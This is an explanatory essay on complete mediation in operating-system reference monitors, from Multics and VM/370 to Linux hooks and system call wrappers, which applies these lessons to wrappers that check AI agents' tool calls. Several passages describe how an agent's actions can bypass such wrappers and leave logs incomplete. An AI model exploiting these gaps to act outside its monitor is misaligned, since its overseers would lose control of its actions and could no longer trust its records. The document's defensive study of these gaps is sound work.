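# Missed access paths in operating-system reference monitors, and what they teach about checking AI agents' tool calls

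## What a reference monitor promises, and what an agent's tool wrapper is

A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource, such as a file, a network connection or another program's memory, and allows or refuses it. The idea dates from 1972, and operating-system designers still measure their access controls against it. Its guarantee fails if even one route to a file skips the check, because a program that takes that route can read the file even if it isn't permitted to. Researchers have repeatedly found such routes, including in systems whose builders focused on preventing them. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Developers often put a layer of checks between the model and its tools, hoping it will provide the same guarantee as a reference monitor.

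### Processes, the kernel and system calls

A process is a running program. It can compute freely within its own memory, but the hardware stops it from directly accessing the disk, the network card or the memory of other processes. Only the kernel, the core program of the operating system, has that access. To read a file, a process therefore makes a system call, in which it passes a request in an agreed form and hands control to the kernel. The kernel then reads the file and returns the result.

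These requests identify objects by name or number. To open a file on Linux, a process passes the file's name as a string. The kernel finds the file, builds an internal record of it and returns a small number, called a file descriptor, which the process uses in later calls. Many flaws in access checking come from the gap between the name or number and the object the kernel ends up using.

When a process asks to read a file, the operating system checks access before allowing the read. Ordinary Linux compares the user running the process with the permissions set by the file's owner. Stricter systems add rules that no owner can waive, such as a rule that a web server may never read the password file, no matter who started the server.

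### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) set out the idea of the reference monitor for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Guards and locked rooms are little help against an attacker who already has an account. Anderson proposed checking every reference a program makes to any data, program or device against a list of what that program's user may do. The combination of hardware and software that does this must be tamper proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". Anderson called the software portion of the monitor and its access control mechanisms the security kernel.

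The demand that the mechanism always be invoked leaves room for exceptions, at a price. If some group of programs runs without the check, Anderson reasoned, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Smallness matters because only analysis can establish that the check works in all cases and that nothing goes round it. Anderson had a low opinion of the alternative, which was to hire a "tiger team" to attack the system. If the team fails to break in, all anyone can say is that the security of the system is unknown. (No team he knew of had failed.)

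His example of a system that broke the rules was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, which made it a reference monitor of a kind. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. The supervisor didn't qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

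Three years later, in 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the second of these demands the name it still has, complete mediation, and defined it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They drew three consequences that are easy to neglect. The rule applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running. The system needs a foolproof way to identify where each request comes from. And if the system stores the results of earlier checks to save time, it must update them whenever permissions change. Saltzer and Schroeder also explained that missed routes last so long because people doing ordinary work do not try improper routes, so a missing check causes no trouble that anyone would notice.

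### Complete mediation, stated exactly

A version precise enough to test against program code runs like this:

> If untrusted programs can reach an entry point, every path from it to a controlled operation on an object *x* includes a check on *x* before the operation, and nothing replaces *x* between the check and the operation.

A controlled operation, such as writing to a file, is one that must not run before a check on its object. An unmediated path reaches a controlled operation without that check. A single unmediated path disproves the claim that the monitor checks every controlled operation, even if thousands of other paths include the check.

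The last condition, that nothing replaces *x*, is needed because a check is worthless if the operation then uses a different object. Suppose a process asks to open a file by name, and the check finds that the name refers to something harmless. Before the kernel opens the file, another process makes the same name refer to a different one. This flaw is a check-to-use gap, known in the literature as time-of-check-to-time-of-use, or TOCTTOU. It has defeated many system call wrappers, programs that inspect requests before the kernel acts on them. It can also occur within a single piece of code. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) points out that following a variable through a program is not enough, because the program may assign a new object to the variable after the check.

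The statement also depends on a correct list of controlled operations. A kernel contains far more security-relevant operations than anyone wants to guard individually. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, therefore define the controlled operations as a subset that a program must go through to reach the rest. If a program can reach some of the others without going through that subset, the data can be exposed even when a proof of complete mediation is valid.

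### The right check and the right rule

Complete mediation requires only that every access be checked in some way. Complete authorization also requires that each access pass the particular checks it needs. For example, if everyone in the accounts department may read a payroll file but only the head of the department may change it, reading and changing the file require different checks. Whether the rules behind those checks are right is a separate question.

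Suppose the kernel has two functions that write to files. The old one checks the access rules, but the programmer of the new one forgot to add the check. A clerk whose program uses the new function can then change salaries, even though the rules forbid it and the old function enforces them. This is a failure of mediation, and also of authorization, because complete authorization includes complete mediation.

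If the new function now has a check, but one that tests only for permission to read, the clerk has that permission and can still change salaries. Mediation is complete because every access passes a check, but authorization is incomplete because this check tests for the wrong permission.

Finally, suppose both functions check for write permission, but the administrator has mistakenly listed the whole department as writers. The clerk can still change salaries even though the monitor meets all of Anderson's requirements, and improving the monitor would not fix this. *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' tool calls, has the same limit, even though its core functions have formal proofs. Its monitor cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy. If an attacker has compromised the directory where the monitor looks up addresses, the monitor can follow its lookup rule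 correctly and still get the wrong address.

### Hooks in the Linux kernel

Around 2000, several groups had built stricter access controls for Linux, each as its own set of changes to the kernel. When the US National Security Agency presented its version, Security-Enhanced Linux, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, preferred a common framework to choosing one of them. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting framework, known as LSM. The kernel provides hooks, which are function calls placed just before the operations they guard, and a separate security module provides the policy. Each hook calls the module to check whether a given subject may perform a given operation on a given object. If the module denies permission, the kernel returns an error and does not perform the operation.

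Zhang and colleagues give the example of the system call lseek, which moves the position in an open file at which the next read or write will start. The process passes a file descriptor, which the kernel uses to look up its own record of the open file. The kernel then calls the hook with that record. If the module returns an error, the function exits without moving the position. Otherwise, it moves the position using the same record the module approved, because the kernel looks up the descriptor only once, before the check.

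Hellwig (2002), in *[PATCH] remove LSM file_llseek hook*, removed the lseek hook that October because other system calls give access to any part of an open file without moving the position. The hook was correctly placed, but the operation behind it was not worth controlling, which shows how much human judgement goes into the list of controlled operations.

LSM's designers did not put their checks at the system call boundary, where every request enters the kernel. Wright and colleagues admit that the boundary was tempting, because a module could intercept calls there without changing the kernel's source. But a check there has only the names and numbers that the process supplied. It has to look up the object itself, duplicating work the kernel is about to do, and the two lookups can produce different objects. It may also lack context that the policy needs. Even inside the kernel, a check can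 come too early. The general function that tests permissions does not receive the name of a directory that a process wants to create, so LSM has a hook in the directory-creating function, right before the creation.

The drawback is that the checks are scattered. The system call boundary is one known place, and Edwards and colleagues note that all controlled operations must eventually go through it. They found no obvious equivalent inside the kernel, because any function may touch a sensitive data structure, and they judged it impractical to verify the hooks by hand. When asked how anyone knew that LSM achieved complete mediation, Crispin Cowan, one of its lead developers, answered "We don't", according to *Linux Security Modules* (2025), a set of lecture slides from UC Riverside. Automated analysis of the hooks began in 2002 and found real gaps.

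A log kept by an LSM module does not record every access attempt. When a process opens a file, the kernel looks up the file, then checks for errors, then applies the ordinary permissions set by the file's owner, all before it calls the module's hook. If one of these steps refuses the request, the kernel usually doesn't call the hook.

### From a model's output to an effect

A language model only produces output. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request and other code carries it out. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent program sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, each with a name and a format for its arguments. The model's reply contains a block that names a tool for running shell commands and gives the command that starts the tests as its argument. The agent program reads the block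 and runs the command as a new process. That process makes system calls, perhaps many thousands, to read source code, write temporary files or contact other machines, and the kernel carries them out. The agent program then sends the command's output back to the model, which may request another call.

Often the tool belongs to someone else's software, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for agents to find and call it. Under the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client inside the agent's application sends the tool's name and arguments to a server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, and leaves consent and access control to application developers.

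A tool wrapper is software between the agent and its tools that allows, refuses or records each call. It can sit inside the agent program, just before the program runs a tool, where it has access to the conversation as well as the tool's name and arguments. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) places its gate there. The gate can stop only the calls that reach it, so the paper treats complete mediation as a condition that the rest of the system has to meet. To help meet it, the paper offers a tool that searches the agent's code for direct calls that avoid the gate. The search misses calls whose target the agent program chooses as it runs, and it does not cover third-party code.

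The wrapper can also be a separate gateway between client and server. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) is the only MCP proxy on that route and runs in its own process, so the agent cannot alter its rules. The paper states that complete mediation depends on there being no other route to the tools, which whoever installs the monitor must ensure.

The third place is the operating system. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts the system calls that a tool makes while it runs, which is much closer to the effects. *Governed MCP* (2026) also works at this level, with a gateway in the kernel. One version of the gate in *Stop Means Stop* relies on the operating system too, restricting the network so that tool processes can reach only the machine where the gate runs.

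A wrapper in the agent program or in a gateway resembles a check at the system call boundary. It is in one known place, and it receives names and strings instead of the objects themselves. The most important difference is that nothing forces an agent's effects to go through the wrapper, whereas the hardware gives a process no way to reach the disk except through the system call boundary. A plug-in can call a function directly. A command that the wrapper has allowed can start a script that opens hundreds of files, though the wrapper receives only one line of text. Some tools run on the model provider's own servers. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code this way, and the work is usually finished before the customer's application receives any record of it, so a wrapper there cannot block it.

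A log of tool calls therefore records only what passed through the wrapper. If it contains no deletion, that is evidence that the agent deleted nothing only to the extent that every way of deleting something goes through the wrapper and appears there as a deletion. Likewise, a guarantee such as "the agent cannot send email without approval" covers the email tool but not a script that contacts a mail server directly. The log can also overstate what the agent did, because an entry marked "allowed" does not establish that anything happened. In *Agenra*, an authorized call uses up part of the agent's quota even if the tool then fails, because the monitor may never receive the outcome.

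## Early security kernels: Multics and VM/370

Multics gave the US Air Force an early chance to compare a working operating system with Anderson's requirements. MIT had begun designing it in the 1960s as a computer utility, one large machine for many users who might have conflicting interests, and Honeywell sold it. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted a single system to serve users with Secret and Top Secret clearances at the same time. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that Honeywell thought Multics was already secure enough and at first declined to work on improving it. So Karger and Schell, Air Force officers who had both worked on Multics at MIT, tried to break into it to produce evidence that it was not secure enough. They bought ordinary computer time on MIT's machine and used no privileged accounts there. They could read the system's source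 code, as could every other user of that machine.

The original report, *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), covers work from March 1972 to June 1973. Karger and Schell looked for flaws and also studied whether Multics could be rebuilt around a reference monitor without fundamental changes for its users, and how much work certification would take. They found a flaw in the hardware, several in the supervisor (the privileged core of the operating system) and more in the surrounding procedures. They concluded that Multics was much better designed than its competitors and was adequate for a "benign" setting in which every user had at least a Secret clearance, but was not safe for open use.

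### Segments and rings

Multics keeps programs and data in segments, blocks of memory that each have their own permissions. For each segment a process can use, the supervisor sets up a descriptor, which contains the segment's location and bits for permission to read, write or execute it. The processor checks the descriptor whenever the program refers to the segment, and blocks the reference if the bits do not allow it. Karger and Schell thought Multics a good candidate because files are segments too, so the hardware's check on every memory reference largely meets the requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

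Protection rings keep the supervisor safe from the programs that call it. Most computers of the time had two levels of privilege, one for the operating system and one for everything else. Multics had eight, numbered 0 to 7, with the core of the supervisor in ring 0 and user programs further out. A program in an outer ring could enter an inner one only through a gate, a segment with a fixed set of entry points.

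At the time, Multics ran on the Honeywell 645, which had no rings in its hardware. The supervisor simulated them by keeping eight sets of descriptors for each process, one per ring, and switching sets whenever the process changed rings. The 645 also had a master mode, in which the processor would run any instruction and made no access checks. Ordinary code could enter a master-mode routine only at its first word, and from there the routine had to protect itself against malicious callers. These routines were therefore exceptions of the kind Anderson had warned about.

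### The hardware check that some instructions skipped

Karger and Schell first asked whether the checking hardware ever failed. A worn component might let a forbidden access through unnoticed, without stopping the machine. They wrote a background program called the Subverter, which regularly attempted operations the hardware should refuse, such as executing privileged instructions and referencing segments without permission. It ran for 1,100 hours on MIT's machine and detected no failure of any security component. It did find an undocumented instruction, which seemed harmless.

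While experimenting with this program, however, Karger and Schell found a sequence of instructions for which the processor made no access check. The 645 had an "execute" instruction, which runs another instruction stored elsewhere in memory. When the two instructions were in certain positions and the second addressed its data in a particular indirect way, the processor read or wrote the data regardless of the permission bits. If the second instruction addressed the same data differently, the check worked normally. Karger and Schell had no complete circuit diagrams and could not determine the exact cause. Honeywell told them informally that the error came from an engineering change made first to the machine at MIT and then to the others.

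The permission bits were right and the circuit that compared them worked, but one route through the processor bypassed that circuit. The 1,100 hours of testing are good evidence that components did not fail, but very weak evidence that every form of access was checked, because a program that repeats the usual forms of access will keep getting the right refusal. Karger and Schell did not look for more flaws of this kind, since one was enough for their purpose.

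### Arguments from a less trusted ring

The supervisor acts for programs that have fewer permissions than it does. Suppose a program asks the supervisor to store a result at an address that the program supplies. If the address lies in a segment that only ring 0 may change, the hardware will allow the write because ring 0 is making it, and the supervisor will damage its own data for a program that could not have changed that data directly. Preventing this requires checking the write against the caller's permissions.

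On the 645, software had to make that check. Each gate's declaration gave the number and types of its arguments and specified whether the supervisor would only read each one or also write to it. A validation routine copied the argument list into ring 0 before examining it, because a second processor might change the arguments partway through. The routine then followed each pointer the caller had supplied and looked up the target in the caller's own set of descriptors.

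The validation routine still missed a class of pointers. The 645 allowed a pointer to pass through an intermediate word that changed each time the processor followed it. The routine followed such a pointer once and reached data the caller was allowed to use, but when the supervisor followed it again, it could reach a different location. Copying the argument list had protected the pointers but not the chain of words behind them, which left a gap between check and use. MIT closed the hole in February 1973 by rejecting any argument pointer with a modifier that allowed this behavior. Karger and Schell, who confirmed the flaw on an Air Force machine still running the older version, thought the repair fixed this particular flaw but not the general problem of validating arguments.

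The next processor, the Honeywell 6180, handled the general problem better. It implemented rings in hardware and, as it computed an address, tracked the least privileged ring that could have influenced the result. It checked the reference against that ring's permissions at the moment of use. A supervisor routine that followed a caller's pointer therefore got only the caller's access, and it did not rely on an earlier check that might not match the actual reference. The 6180's privileged mode also left access checking on, unlike the old master mode.

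Even so, a quick look at the new machine turned up new holes. For example, the 6180 could restrict calls into a gate segment to its proper entry points, but the software had not set the limit, so a caller could jump into the middle of the gate and skip the code that came first. On February 25, 1974, Saltzer (1974) sent Schell and others *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which collected the verified problems that MIT had not yet fixed on its own system.

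The Air Force pair also tested whether a record of activity would help after a break-in. Multics recorded little beyond the date each file was last changed. They rehearsed on the Air Force's own Multics machine at Rome, New York, then attacked the one at MIT and altered the dates that would have given them away, which showed that a log is no help once an intruder can write to it.

### VM/370 and the trouble with input and output

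IBM's VM/370 kept users apart differently, by giving each one a virtual machine, an imitation of a whole System/370 computer that could run any operating system. When a program issued an instruction that would affect the real machine, the processor passed it to VM/370's control program instead of running it, and the control program carried out a safe equivalent. A system of this kind is called a virtual machine monitor, or hypervisor.

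Donovan and Madnick (1975), in *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity*, compared the design's three levels with the two of a conventional system and argued that the extra level improved both security and reliability. An intruder in an application would have to defeat the guest operating system and then the control program. That argument is reasonable for an intruder who starts in the application, but it is weaker for a user who owns the virtual machine, because that user controls the guest operating system from the start and has only the control program to defeat.

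A year later, *Penetrating an Operating System* (Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips, 1976) described how a team listed suspected design flaws in VM/370 and then tested them. Most of the weaknesses they found involved input and output. They also concluded that the relative simplicity of VM/370's design was its best protection, which agrees with Anderson's demand for a small monitor.

Input and output are awkward on a System/370 because a separate piece of hardware called a channel, rather than the processor, moves data between memory and devices such as disks. The operating system writes a channel program, which is a list of commands with the memory addresses to use, and starts the channel. The channel then runs by itself while the processor does something else.

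For ordinary memory references, VM/370 relied on the processor's address translation, which turned every address in a virtual machine into a real one inside that user's share of memory. The channel bypassed this translation and used real addresses. So when a virtual machine tried to start a transfer, the control program had to read the whole channel program, work out what every command would do, and build a copy with safe addresses for the channel to run. This was far harder than comparing permission bits, and the control program had to do it in software for many kinds of device. A mistake in understanding any command could send data into another user's memory.

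Some channel programs also changed themselves as they ran, by reading data from a disk into their own later commands. The control program could inspect the list of commands before it ran and find nothing wrong, but the channel would then act on different addresses. Hypervisors at first banned such programs. IBM later added hardware that translates and checks addresses during the transfer. Like the 6180's repair, this moved the check to the place where the access happens.

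Channels were nonetheless easier to check than memory-mapped devices, because starting a channel took a privileged instruction and the control program could inspect every attempt. On Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-11, programs operated devices by writing to particular memory addresses, and a hypervisor had to catch and interpret each write. Karger and Schell had not examined input and output in Multics, and they listed it as one of the major areas still to be studied.

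### Making the kernel small enough to audit

Karger and Schell shared Anderson's view of tiger teams, so patching the holes on MIT's list would not have resolved the concerns in their 1974 report. Honeywell and the Air Force added controls to Multics based on security clearances, and in 1985 the improved system earned a B2 rating, a middling-to-high grade on the US government's scale. But Karger and Schell held that open use required rebuilding the system around a verifiable security kernel.

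Honeywell, MIT, the research company MITRE and the Air Force began that work in 1974. The supervisor in ring 0 had grown to about 628,000 bytes of code and fixed data, which was very large for 1973, and much of it did not need to be there. For example, the dynamic linker, which connects a running program to the routines it calls, ran with full privilege while reading complicated structures that users had built. It was therefore another place where the supervisor had to validate arguments from a less trusted ring. MIT's researchers moved the linker into the user's ring. A mistake in it could then harm only the program that used it, and the supervisor no longer had to validate those arguments.

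In *The Multics Kernel Design Project*, Schroeder, Clark and Saltzer said they aimed to produce an auditable version of Multics. They had finished their engineering experiments and found the effects on speed and size encouraging. They had also found many subtle dependencies between modules inside the supervisor. These matter to an auditor, who cannot judge a module alone if its behaviour depends on several others. They concluded that verifiable kernels "may someday be feasible".

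Nobody built the full kernel. In August 1976 Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to all the Air Force's computer security work, including its part in this project. Karger and Schell regarded the work as successful and, by military standards, cheap, and wrote that users in all three services had supported it.

### How the VAX kernel argued that it covered everything

In the 1980s Digital tried again on its VAX computers, with Karger on the team. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a hypervisor that was itself a security kernel. Its target was A1, the highest rating on the government's scale. It ran Digital's standard operating systems, VMS and ULTRIX-32, in separate virtual machines. Users kept their software, and the code that had to be correct was much smaller than either operating system.

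The case for complete mediation began with the processor's instructions. Only the kernel ran in the most privileged ring, so no guest could reach the real memory tables or devices directly. Any instruction that could change the machine's real state, or whose result depended on that state, had to trap to the kernel or be safe to run without it. A reviewer can check this one instruction at a time, which is much more manageable than tracing every path through an operating system.

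The original VAX design failed this test. Several of its instructions were sensitive in this sense but not privileged, so a guest could run them without involving the kernel. One let any program read the processor's status, including the ring it was actually running in. Digital's engineers changed the processor's microcode, the low-level program that implements its instructions, to handle these cases. They also had to fit the guest's four rings into three, because VMS used all four of the VAX's rings and the kernel had taken one.

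VAX programs, like those on the PDP-11, normally operated devices by writing to memory addresses. The team had guest systems request input and output through an explicit call to the kernel, rather than having the kernel interpret each write. Requests therefore arrived at one known place in a form designed for checking. The A1 rating also required a formal specification of the kernel and an argument that the code matched it.

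This is a far stronger basis for claiming complete mediation than a long run of tests. It still depends on two things outside the kernel's code: a correct list of sensitive instructions and a processor that behaves as its manual describes. The 645's execute instruction had violated the second condition, and even a careful proof about the Multics supervisor would have succeeded despite the flaw. Digital never sold VAX/SVS, and *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) includes the reasons for the project's cancellation among its lessons, along with its reference monitor architecture and use of layers.

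### What Karger and Schell thought everyone had ignored

By 2002 Karger and Schell believed that security had got worse. They wrote that mainstream systems left out many protections that Multics had in the early 1970s, and that vendors were trying to add security to designs that had not been structured for it. Some of the missing protections were ordinary. Multics was written mainly in PL/I, a language whose compiled code keeps strings within a maximum length, and its hardware prevented data from being executed as instructions. As a result, Multics had almost none of the buffer overflows (writes past the end of a block of memory) that troubled later systems.

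They were just as worried about size. They compared the 1973 supervisor with Security-Enhanced Linux, whose module and example policy were an estimated 1,767,000 bytes, nearly three times the supervisor's size, not counting Linux itself. The comparison is a bit unfair because a large table of rules is not the same burden to audit as an equal amount of supervisor code, but an auditor would have to read both.

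Karger and Schell warned most strongly about deliberate sabotage. During the evaluation they had planted a trap door, a hidden way around the protection, in the Multics development system at MIT. They had made it harmless unless someone changed it further. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software. Although the report hinted at the trap door, nobody found it until about a year after publication, and then only because it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. A saboteur can make a trap door open only to a secret key that no tester will guess, so Karger and Schell considered ordinary testing and friendly hacking useless against this kind of attack. Karger worked in a laboratory that did friendly hacking, and he thought it worthwhile for finding other flaws. As proof that the better method worked, they offered the VAX kernel and GEMSOS, a kernel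 with an A1 rating that ran on ordinary Intel-compatible processors.

Shapiro (2004), in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, agreed that UNIX and Windows had failed to keep or replace the foundations of Multics's security, but disagreed about why. In his account, Multics failed for economic reasons. By the time it went on sale in 1973, it was expensive, tied to one maker's hardware and designed for central sharing, just as cheap departmental machines were arriving. He also thought it remarkable how many of its ideas later systems had adopted. He argued that segments and multiple rings had proved unnecessary, and that two privilege levels with ordinary paged memory were sufficient.

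One of his two main examples, the Gemini project, is weak. It produced GEMSOS, which Karger and Schell had named as one of the rare systems that did use the segments in Intel's processors. KeyKOS, which ran many small isolated processes on commodity hardware, supports him better. If he is right about KeyKOS, a kernel can mediate every access without the particular machinery of Multics, as long as the hardware leaves programs no other way to reach what the kernel protects.

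## System call wrappers: checking requests before the kernel reads them

Karger and Schell wanted operating systems rebuilt around small kernels, but in the 1990s most people who worried about security ran ordinary Unix systems they couldn't rebuild. Many of them instead put a system call wrapper in front of the unmodified kernel. The wrapper checked each of a program's calls against a policy and allowed or refused it.

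### Janus and Systrace

*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) introduced Janus, a wrapper for the programs a web browser starts to display downloaded files. One such program, ghostscript, displays documents written in PostScript, a full programming language, and older versions let a malicious document read or change the user's files. Ghostscript had more than 60,000 lines of code, and the Janus team thought it unrealistic to rewrite programs like it securely.

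Janus used a debugging facility in the Solaris operating system that lets one process watch another's system calls and block them. It refused any call that no rule allowed. Some calls were always allowed, such as reading from a file that was already open, and others were always refused, such as mounting a disk. Janus had to check individual requests only for calls like "open", where the decision depends on which file the program names. Since a program can't read a file by name without opening it first, Janus did most of its file checking at "open" and didn't check the far more frequent reads and writes.

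The team decided against changing the kernel because users would have needed an administrator to install the change, and a mistake in kernel code could have exposed the whole machine. They argued that a wrapper could not make security worse, because the kernel's own permission checks would still apply if it failed. The place to check requests was also obvious. Robert Watson (2015), a Cambridge computer scientist who later became a leading critic of wrappers, notes in a lecture that wrappers also needed no kernel source code, so an outside company could add one to an operating system it hadn't written.

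The wrapper must sit where the program cannot avoid it. Some early wrappers replaced the library functions that Unix programs normally use to make system calls. Jain and Sekar (2000) pointed out in *User-Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* that a program can skip the library and make the call directly.

*Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) presented Systrace, a wrapper for Linux, Mac OS X, NetBSD and OpenBSD that was also meant to make policies easier to write. The user ran a program normally while Systrace recorded its system calls and turned them into rules. On later runs, Systrace referred any call the rules didn't cover to the user or refused it. The company monkey.org, which sold Unix accounts, used Systrace to confine more than 200 users and generated policies for about 250 programs. On average, a policy allowed 71 of the several hundred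 system calls that Unix systems usually have. An attacker who took over one of these programs could not use most of the kernel's system calls. This protection doesn't depend on interpreting file names correctly, because the wrapper refuses calls outside the policy outright.

### One request to open a file

By this time Janus had a small kernel module, which intercepted calls, and a separate process called the monitor, which held the policy. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes how the two handle a call. Suppose a program is working in the directory /home/ana/drafts, and its policy allows it to open files only there. When the program tries to open "notes.txt", the module catches the call in the kernel, suspends the program and notifies the monitor. The monitor gets the details from the module, makes its decision and sends it back. If the monitor allows the call, the kernel processes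 it as usual. Otherwise the program gets an error.

The monitor starts with only the number that identifies the call as "open", some flags that include whether the program is requesting write access, and the address in the program's memory of the string "notes.txt". To work out which file that string refers to, the monitor has to find out which directory the program is working in and which directory it treats as the top of the file system, because the latter can also differ between Unix processes. It then has to follow the path, including any symbolic links, which are entries that redirect to another path, before it can compare the result with the policy.

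When the kernel resumes the call, it repeats this work. It reads the string from the program's memory, starts from the program's current directory, follows the links, applies the ordinary file permissions and opens the file it reaches. In the basic design, only the answer "allow" carries over from the monitor's lookup. If the two lookups end at different files, the program can read and write a file that the monitor never approved.

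### Garfinkel's five classes of failure

After working on several rewrites of Janus, Garfinkel sorted the failures he had encountered into five classes. They come mostly from building one tool on Unix, so they don't show how common each failure was elsewhere. The list is still useful because most of the failures result from the wrapper's position outside the kernel rather than from careless programming.

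Janus made mistakes when it duplicated the kernel's work. Its policies could depend on a connection's protocol, for example by letting a web server accept connections over TCP but not UDP. Janus recorded the protocol when a program created a socket and checked that record later. The record could be wrong, because the programmers had overlooked a system call that makes an existing descriptor refer to a different socket. They were experienced Unix programmers, and several other people read the code, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The developers fixed it by having Janus get the protocol from the kernel instead of keeping its own record. Janus had also worked out full path names in its own code and got some of them wrong, partly because certain paths have different meanings for different processes. The developers replaced that code with a call to the kernel's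 own routine, which made the policy engine several hundred lines shorter.

**Overlooking indirect routes.** This class is the closest to the unmediated path defined earlier. A Unix process can receive a file descriptor that another process has already opened, and so gain access to a file without calling "open". A program that is not allowed to create files can still create one by crashing, if the system saves an image of its memory to disk. It may also be able to ask a system service outside the wrapper to fetch something for it. Improving the check on "open" would not close any of these routes. Provos accepted that Systrace could not recognise services outside the wrapper, and left policy writers to consider them before letting a program contact one.

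**Races** are gaps between check and use. The monitor bases its decision on things that another process or thread can change before the kernel acts, such as a file name in shared memory, a link in the file system, or a current directory shared by a program's threads. (Threads are parts of a program that run at the same time in the same memory.) Janus avoided the problem with threads by not supporting programs that used them. Working out the full path before the check does not prevent races, because another process can still replace a directory in that path with a link afterwards.

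Provos believed that Systrace had solved the problem of races between check and use. It stored the resolved file name in kernel memory, made the kernel use that copy, and stopped it from following links when it opened the file. But Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum wrote in *Ostia* (2004) that no wrapper of this type had fully dealt with races. In a 2007 post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson reported that programs could bypass several wrappers, including Systrace, by changing data between check and use, because system calls are not atomic.

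**Allowing an unsafe subset of a complex interface.** A wrapper permits some calls and refuses others, but calls that look harmless separately can be harmful together. Garfinkel illustrates this with a series of rules meant to prevent problems with symbolic links. Banning the creation of links to protected files fails because unsafe links may already exist. Extending the ban to renaming links also fails, because a program can rename the directory that contains one. An option tells the kernel to refuse a path whose last part is a link, but any directory earlier in the path can still be a link. Garfinkel concluded that refusing calls could not solve the problem in general.

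**Side effects of refusals.** Many system services start with an administrator's privileges and use a system call to give them up before handling outside input. Many never check whether the call worked, so if a wrapper refuses it, they carry on with full privileges. Garfinkel found this flaw in several common FreeBSD services after a casual look. He recommended letting programs give up privileges whenever they ask, or stopping the program if the policy forbids it. A wrapper can therefore make security worse, contrary to the first Janus paper's argument, which was reasonable for a document viewer with an ordinary user's permissions but does not extend to services that start with more.

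### Having a trusted process open the file

Ostia, which Garfinkel and colleagues built after Janus, avoids the double lookup by having a trusted helper process both check the request and open the file. A kernel module blocks every call that would give the program direct access to a file or network connection by name. When the program calls "open", the kernel redirects the call to code that Ostia has loaded into the program's memory, and this code sends the request to the helper. The helper checks the policy, opens the file, and returns a descriptor, which the program then uses to read and write the file directly.

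The helper now has its own copies of the file name and current directory, which the program can't change partway through a request. The file system is still shared, so the helper has to open files carefully. Garfinkel's earlier paper described a way to do this by following the path one directory at a time and checking each step. A wrapper like Janus couldn't rely on this method because ordinary programs don't open files that way, but Ostia only has to implement it correctly in the helper. The code in the program's memory doesn't have to be trusted, because the blocked calls stay blocked even if the program tampers with it.

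The helper must open files as if it were the program, so it keeps its own record of the program's current directory and user identity. This resembles the imitation Garfinkel had warned against, but it is safer here because the helper's record determines which file gets opened, and no second lookup in the kernel can give a different result. A mistake could still make the helper act under the wrong identity. The team took much of this code from the Linux kernel and did not find it hard to write.

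Ostia needed only about 200 lines of C in the kernel, compared with 1,400 for Janus, and it could run programs with several threads. The cost was speed:

| Test | No wrapper | Janus | Ostia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening one file | 3.9 microseconds | 20.4 microseconds | 31.2 microseconds |
| Building a small program from source | 8.1 seconds | 8.8 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| Opening and closing a million files, split among 100 processes | 3.9 seconds | 376 seconds | 31.9 seconds |

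Building software is close to a worst case because it opens so many files. Serving web pages, decompressing a file and encoding audio all took less than 1% longer under either wrapper. Janus did poorly with 100 processes because it sent every request through a single monitor, whereas Ostia gave each process its own helper.

Delegation also concentrates privilege in the helpers. By Anderson's reasoning, they become part of the security apparatus and must be trustworthy themselves. FreeBSD's Casper library is a present-day version of this arrangement, with services that perform tasks such as looking up network addresses for confined programs. In *Enhancing the Casper Library Security with Mandatory Access Control*, Wang and Hsu (2026) point out that these services run with standard privileges and so expose the system to unauthorized access. They propose using FreeBSD's kernel access control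 framework to confine the services too.

### Moving the check, or narrowing the requests

Janus had already moved part of its work into the kernel. Its module copied file names and network addresses into kernel memory as soon as a call arrived, and made the kernel use the copies. This stopped a program from changing its arguments after the check, but did not protect against changes in the file system. The copying took up about a quarter of the module's code. It also required the kernel to accept arguments stored in its own memory, so if the module failed to redirect a pointer, the program might gain access to kernel memory.

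Putting the whole check in the kernel goes further, because the check can then apply to the object the kernel is about to use. LSM placed its hooks there for this reason, and Watson's 2007 post recommended the approach, naming LSM among the frameworks that offered it. Garfinkel and colleagues had argued against it because a mistake in kernel code could expose the whole machine, while a mistake in a separate monitor usually defeats only the wrapper. They noted that SubDomain, a fairly small system that restricted file access from inside the kernel, added 4,500 lines of code. They also pointed to ptrace, Linux's standard facility for tracing processes, which had significant vulnerabilities in two successive kernel series even though it had fewer than 300 lines and experienced kernel developers maintained it.

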